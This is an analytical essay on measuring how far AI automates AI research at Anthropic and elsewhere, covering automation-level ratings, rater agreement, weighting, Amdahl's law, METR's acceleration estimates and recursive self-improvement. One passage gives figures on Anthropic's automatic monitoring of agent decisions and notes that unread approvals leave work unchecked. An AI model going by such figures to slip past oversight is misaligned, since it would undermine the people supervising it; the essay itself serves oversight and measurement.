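Careful raters could disagree about whether a session with these average figures is AL3 or AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude made 80% of the execution decisions, which sounds like completing most of the task, but the person made most of the calls, which is part of the definition of AL3. A typical session had about four exchanges, so the person came back several times, sometimes to direct the work closely and sometimes just to approve it.

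The two-part rating also shows cases that a single scale hides. The percentages in this table are invented, except in the second row.

| Work | Planning by AI | Execution by AI | Epoch AI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher dictates every change | 5% | 60% | AL2 or AL3 |
| Average Claude Code session | 30% | 80% | AL3 or AL4 |
| Agent receives a goal and chooses the method | 80% | 95% | AL4 |
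| AI chooses the experiments and a person carries them out | 80% | 10% | Perhaps AL2 |

The last row matters most for human control. In that row, AI makes the decisions that shape the research, but the task gets a low automation level because a person does the labour. Such cases will become more common if AI's judgement improves faster than its access to clusters and equipment, and an index based on the single scale would barely reflect them.

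A count of decisions can also mislead, because choosing the research question and choosing the size of a chart can each count as one planning decision. The study's checks don't establish who made the decisions, either. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code, but this confirms only the kind of work done. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed on the majority of sessions. It considers many sessions too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard of truth.

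The figures describe Claude Code users in general, and only a small part of them are AI researchers. They also leave out non-interactive use, where agents run without a person in the conversation. Anthropic calls that a substantial share of activity, and Claude probably makes the largest share of the decisions there. Claude's share of planning decisions across all coding work may therefore be higher than 30%.

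The same model does more of the work for users who are expert at the task, which complicates any rating of automation. In sessions where the user seemed to be a novice, each prompt led Claude to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output. For experts, the figures were 12 actions and 3,200 words, and part of the difference remained after Anthropic allowed for the kind and value of the work. Some of the rise in Anthropic's index could therefore come from researchers who have learned to write better requests, and another company with the same model but less experienced staff might report a lower figure.

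### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap and can capture what the records miss, since researchers know which ideas were their own. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how little a small survey can support. In its February risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

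In a May 2026 review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's published assessment of Opus 4.6 drew on 16 employees, and that sample size alone is a serious limit. If 17% of all Anthropic's researchers thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). So even a unanimous "no" is compatible with one researcher in six disagreeing, and more if the people chosen were not typical. Wrongly counting a single answer as "no" would also shift the result by more than 6 percentage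 points.

The wording of the question matters just as much. "Can the model replace an entry-level researcher?" calls for a yes-or-no answer about a whole job. A model could go from doing a tenth of the job to doing nine-tenths of it without changing anybody's answer. METR raised a related objection that the report's whole argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounted for Anthropic's planned changes but kept that objection and the one about calibration.

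METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on the lack of any public report since the model's release that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. It recommended that future surveys use larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning.

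A task list would let a company ask more specific questions. It could ask each researcher about the last five tasks she finished, what level AI reached on each, and what she did herself. People can remember a recent task better than they can estimate a model's effect on the whole company. Their answers could also be compared directly with ratings from the work records, and where the two disagree, somebody could look at the task and find out why.

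Another reader suggested in the comments at Redwood Research that independent forecasters write the survey they would like to see and let the companies run it, because the companies may not have had time to work out what to ask. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical about what Anthropic infers from its staff's productivity figures, but calls better measurement "hard but doable".

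### No common list across companies

Anthropic uses Epoch AI's automation scale, and OpenAI has sorted its agents' activity into Epoch AI's six phases of research. The two companies' figures measure different things, so comparing them can't show which company has automated more of its experimental design.

OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI says such figures are relatively easy to measure but can be hard to interpret. If a researcher runs three times as many experiments as last year, agents may be doing her coding, or she may be running smaller experiments or choosing them less carefully. OpenAI adds that as automation increases, the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and a count of experiments doesn't measure that shift.

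Business Today reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could publish comparable measurements regularly, though it acknowledges that no standard method exists. The scale alone won't make the figures comparable. Suppose that at two companies, a researcher chooses an experiment and an agent writes and debugs the code. One company records three tasks, rates choosing the experiment AL1 and writing and debugging the code AL4, and reports that AI leads 67% of the work. The other records a single task, "run an experiment", rates it AL3, and reports 0%. The companies would need to agree on the tasks, on how to divide long pieces of work, and on what counts as evidence that a person supervised.

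"Supervised" is the hardest of these to verify. An engineer who approves fifty pieces of work a day without reading them satisfies the wording of AL4, although nobody is checking the work. Anthropic's separate monitoring figures give an idea of the volume. Its automatic online monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so they don't replace a colleague who reads the code. The figures also don't measure how closely staff read what they approve. Chan and colleagues suggest looking back at past projects to find out how effective oversight was.

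### How to test whether raters agree

Before anyone relies on a change of a few points in such an index, independent raters should check how often they give the same ratings. In a fairly small test, an evaluator could draw 300 tasks from the company's records, with enough from each level, and fix where each task begins and ends so that the raters don't disagree about that too. Two outside researchers would then rate each task from the same records, without seeing Claude's rating or each other's. At twenty minutes a task, this would take each of them 100 hours.

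The plain percentage of agreement would be misleading, because most tasks are at AL3 and raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of tasks on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned levels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the raters' proportions match Anthropic's August figures (10% of tasks at AL2 or below, 64% at AL3 and 26% at AL4), chance agreement is 0.10² + 0.64² + 0.26² ≈ 0.49. Raters who agreed on 70% of tasks would then have a kappa of only about 0.41, and they would need to agree on 90% to reach 0.80. An evaluator who draws extra tasks from the rarer levels would use the proportions in that sample instead. A weighted version of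 kappa counts a disagreement between AL3 and AL4 as smaller than one between AL1 and AL4.

The outside raters can then compare their ratings with Claude's. If the raters agree with each other but not with Claude, the model is probably the problem. If the raters disagree with each other, the definitions or the records are too vague, and a better model won't help. The people who did the work should also rate a portion of the tasks, because they remember thinking that the records don't show. To test for favouritism, the evaluator could replace "Claude" in the records with a neutral label such as "the agent", or have another company's model do the rating. Running an open-weight model on Anthropic's own computers would avoid sending the records outside the company.

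Outsiders have already had this kind of access. Anthropic shared internal data with METR over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that the details could have shown competitors how to go faster (statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

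METR remained uncertain despite its access. It writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

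Agreement statistics would be easier to publish than the evidence behind them, because a table of how often two raters and Claude chose each level would reveal no training methods or results. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as the index. These evaluators could run the test on the existing records and repeat it whenever Anthropic changes the model that does the rating.

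## Adding task ratings up into one figure

Raters could agree on the level of every task and still publish very different totals, because somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a research team spends 40% of its time coding, 20% running experiments, 20% analysing results, 10% deciding what to try and 10% communicating. AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else. If the evaluator counts coding as automated and the rest as not, the share automated is

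Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of task *i*, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if AI has automated the task and 0 if it hasn't. The result depends almost entirely on the weights.

| Weights | Calculation | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Each class counts equally | 1 of 5 classes | 20% |
| Hours before AI | 40 of 100 hours | 40% |
| Each listed task counts equally, and six of the ten tasks are coding | 6 of 10 tasks | 60% |
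| Hours with AI | 4 of 64 hours | 6% |

The 60% comes from a list that describes coding in more detail than anything else. A stage-based list that repeats coding under every stage also inflates coding's share. The 6% comes from current timesheets. The same project now takes 64 hours instead of 100, and only four of them go to coding, so the class in which AI has done best almost disappears from the total. Time weights should therefore come from a period before AI did much of the work.

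A company that wants to know how much of its old workload AI has taken over needs the 40% figure. Equal class weights are better for measuring how many kinds of work AI can do. An evaluator could also weight classes by importance. For example, a research director who considers planning vital might give deciding a weight of 40% and coding 10%, which would make the share 10%. But those weights can't be checked against timesheets.

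Averaging the automation levels can also mislead. If coding takes 40% of a team's time and is at AL4, and everything else is at AL1, the time-weighted average is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. A reader could conclude that AI mostly "assists" the team, although none of its work is at AL2. Averaging also assumes that the step from AL1 to AL2 is as large as the step from AL3 to AL4, which the definitions don't support. Counting only the work at AL4 or above avoids this assumption but misses a task's rise from AL1 to AL3. Reporting the share of work at each level is more informative than either method.

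### From a share to a speed-up

None of these shares measures how much faster the team works. If the team does its tasks in sequence and the workload stays fixed, 100 hours of work becomes 60 + 40/10 = 64 hours. The speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. For any set of tasks it is

1 / Σ(*w*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the task's share of time before AI and *s*ᵢ is how many times faster AI makes it. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

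Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Speeding up coding further could save only four more hours, while making analysis twice as fast would save ten and raise the overall speed-up to 1.85.

Averaging the speed-ups is a mistake. The result, 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, is right only if the team keeps spending 40 hours on coding and has a use for ten times as much code.

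### When tasks can replace one another

Sometimes the team does have a use for more code. It might write ten quick versions of an experiment instead of spending a week deciding which version to try, much as the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun made thousands of training runs. Economists describe this kind of replacement with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to analysis, the team uses σ% more coding relative to analysis. The speed-up is then

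*G* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The formula raises each task's speed-up to the power σ − 1, averages the results using the old time shares as weights, and then raises that average to the power 1/(σ − 1). When σ is exactly 1, it becomes a product, here 10^0.4. The formula assumes that the team redistributes its hours in the best possible way.

| σ | Speed-up with coding ten times faster | Ceiling with instant coding | Share of hours then spent on coding (ten times faster) |
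|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | 1.56 | 1.67 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.51 | None | 40% |
| 2 | 4.60 | None | 87% |

Amdahl's law is the case where σ is zero. When σ is between 0 and 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up still limit the overall speedup, but the limit is higher than under Amdahl's law. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit, and when σ is 2, the simple average of 4.6 is correct.

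The last column suggests a way to estimate σ from time records. σ is probably below 1 if researchers spend a smaller share of their hours on coding after agents arrive, and above 1 if they spend a larger share. The estimate would be rough, because a company may also have hired more engineers or started running larger experiments. Using a single σ for all tasks is also a simplification, since no amount of code replaces permission to use the cluster.

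### Compute limits and a changing workload

Writing an experiment's code faster doesn't make the experiment run faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of human work and five of waiting for the cluster. If AI speeds up the human work by a factor of 1.56, the whole project speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.32), or about 1.22. If the cluster is always full and researchers already prepare the next experiment while the last one runs, faster coding adds no experiments, and the team benefits only if AI helps it run smaller experiments or choose better ones.

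The workload can also change. If people spend ten extra hours checking AI's code, the total rises from 64 hours to 74 and the speed-up falls to 1.35. If agents instead make half of the communication unnecessary, the total is 59 hours and the speed-up is 1.69. This exceeds Amdahl's ceiling of 1.67, which assumes a fixed workload. The share can also change even if AI does nothing new. With equal class weights, adding a class for checking lowers the share from 20% to 17%, and removing all communication raises it to 25%.

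New tasks make staff estimates particularly hard to interpret. Redwood Research suggests that estimates of acceleration based on employees' accounts should allow for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. For example, a researcher might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding at ten times her old speed. Without AI, the same output would have taken her 200 hours of coding plus 20 hours of other work, so she could honestly report that she is 5.5 times as productive. But if most of the code draws charts that she would not otherwise have wanted, her research has not advanced 5.5 times as fast.

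### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

An evaluator can avoid task weights by measuring how quickly a company's models improve, as METR did in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth. METR also had data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

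METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because of choices in the analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
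| Growth of AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

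The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

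*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of comments that now covers METR's assessment, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's had no such change until late 2025. The rate of improvement therefore doubled once at each company, and Anthropic's doubling could have come from the same use of large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

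This is a serious objection to the 80% figure and a weaker one to the measured doubling. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. A new training method could change the pace of growth once and leave it steady afterward, which is what nostalgebraist sees in the sparse public data, whereas growth should keep getting faster if AI's help keeps increasing. METR cites signs that some growth rates have risen further, but a year of scores is too short to show which explanation is right.

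AECI is also restricted to well-specified tasks, so it could overstate progress on work such as choosing a research direction. Naam finds that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's time horizons imply. But that evidence comes from a different company, and METR notes that AECI has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

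### Why a doubling can't confirm a 26% share

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, AI was in the lead (AL4) on 26% of the company's AI R&D in August. We can generously treat the index's percentages as shares of the hours the work took before AI. If AL4 work is now ten times faster and the 10% of work at AL2 or below is no faster, the total speed-up depends on how much faster the remaining 64%, at AL3, has become.

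| Speed-up of AL3 work | Total speed-up by Amdahl's law |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| 1.7 times | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 2.9 |

These results span almost the whole range that METR considers plausible, but the share is 26% in every row, so METR's finding neither confirms nor refutes it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous contributions. This suggests that AL3 work, which the headline figure leaves out, may account for much of the gain.

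Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is about double the figure staff gave a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The rate of measured progress has only about doubled. Both figures could be accurate, since the extra output may include low-value tasks, experiments still need computing power, and further improvements may be harder to find.

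Anthropic's safety threshold depends on the pace of progress, not on a share of tasks, so no value of the R&D Automation Index could show whether Anthropic has met it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research. Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

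### Feedback from one model to the next

Amdahl's law describes a single gain, but faster research also produces better models, which may speed up research again. The size of the second gain depends on which tasks the new model improves. In the example, a successor that writes code 100 times faster instead of ten raises the team's speed-up from 1.56 to only 1.66. A successor that keeps the tenfold coding speed-up and doubles the speed of analysis raises it to 1.85.

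Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this feedback for the whole of AI R&D. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if

ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ > 1

The first term, ε₁, measures how existing algorithms affect the pace of new improvements. It tends to be below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The product is the feedback through AI. ε₂ measures how much gains in model capability speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and ε₃ measures how much algorithmic improvements raise that capability. With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the acceleration dies out. If ε₂ rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself.

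Cunningham and colleagues describe how ε₂ can fall if agents help with some parts of research but lack the taste for others, because scarce human labour then limits progress on the rest. A shortage of computing power for experiments can have the same effect. Readers can therefore infer little about the strength of the feedback from a 26% share unless they also know what limits the other tasks.

They tentatively estimate that the acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI R&D productivity by at least 15%. The actual figure since coding agents appeared has been around 9%, though it seems to be rising. They derived the 9% partly from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the same weaknesses as those reports. They also warn that models might improve at optimising AI R&D benchmarks without improving much at other economically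 valuable work, in which case rapid progress on AECI would not spread to the wider economy.

METR's later finding suggests the loop is stronger but doesn't show that it can sustain itself, since a company could double its pace once and then stay there. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling achieved mostly through more research labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block such gains from the start. It doesn't rule out a shortage that limits them later. He now expects AI to automate AI R&D fully much sooner than he did, but has raised his estimate of a runaway acceleration after that point only moderately. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as more detailed data arrived, and it isn't confident in that assessment.

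### What an index should publish

Readers can't recalculate a headline share unless the company publishes what went into it. For each class of work, the company should publish the number of tasks, the human hours they took in a fixed base period, and the share at each automation level. It should also publish the task list with a version number, so readers can see when somebody splits, adds or removes a task. Finally, it should say which model or people rated the tasks and how often independent raters agreed with those ratings.

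Evaluators should report the total under at least three sets of weights: hours spent in the base period, equal weight for each class, and equal weight for each task. If AI's share rises under all three, the trend is probably not due to the weighting. If it rises only when each task counts equally, evaluators should check whether the company has started recording more small coding jobs. They should report a speed-up estimate separately and state its assumptions about substitution and computing power.

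Some of these data are commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions show, so a company could publish ranges instead. If readers knew only that coding took 30 to 50% of the team's hours in the example, they could still use Amdahl's law to calculate that the speed-up is between 1.37 and 1.82. Outside evaluators with access to the exact hours could confirm that the ranges are accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues list further data that companies could feasibly share. The most useful would be how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the company, how the company divides R&D spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If companies published these figures alongside the task ratings, outsiders could check whether progress speeds up as AI's share of the work rises, or whether limited computing power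 and the remaining human tasks keep it from speeding up.
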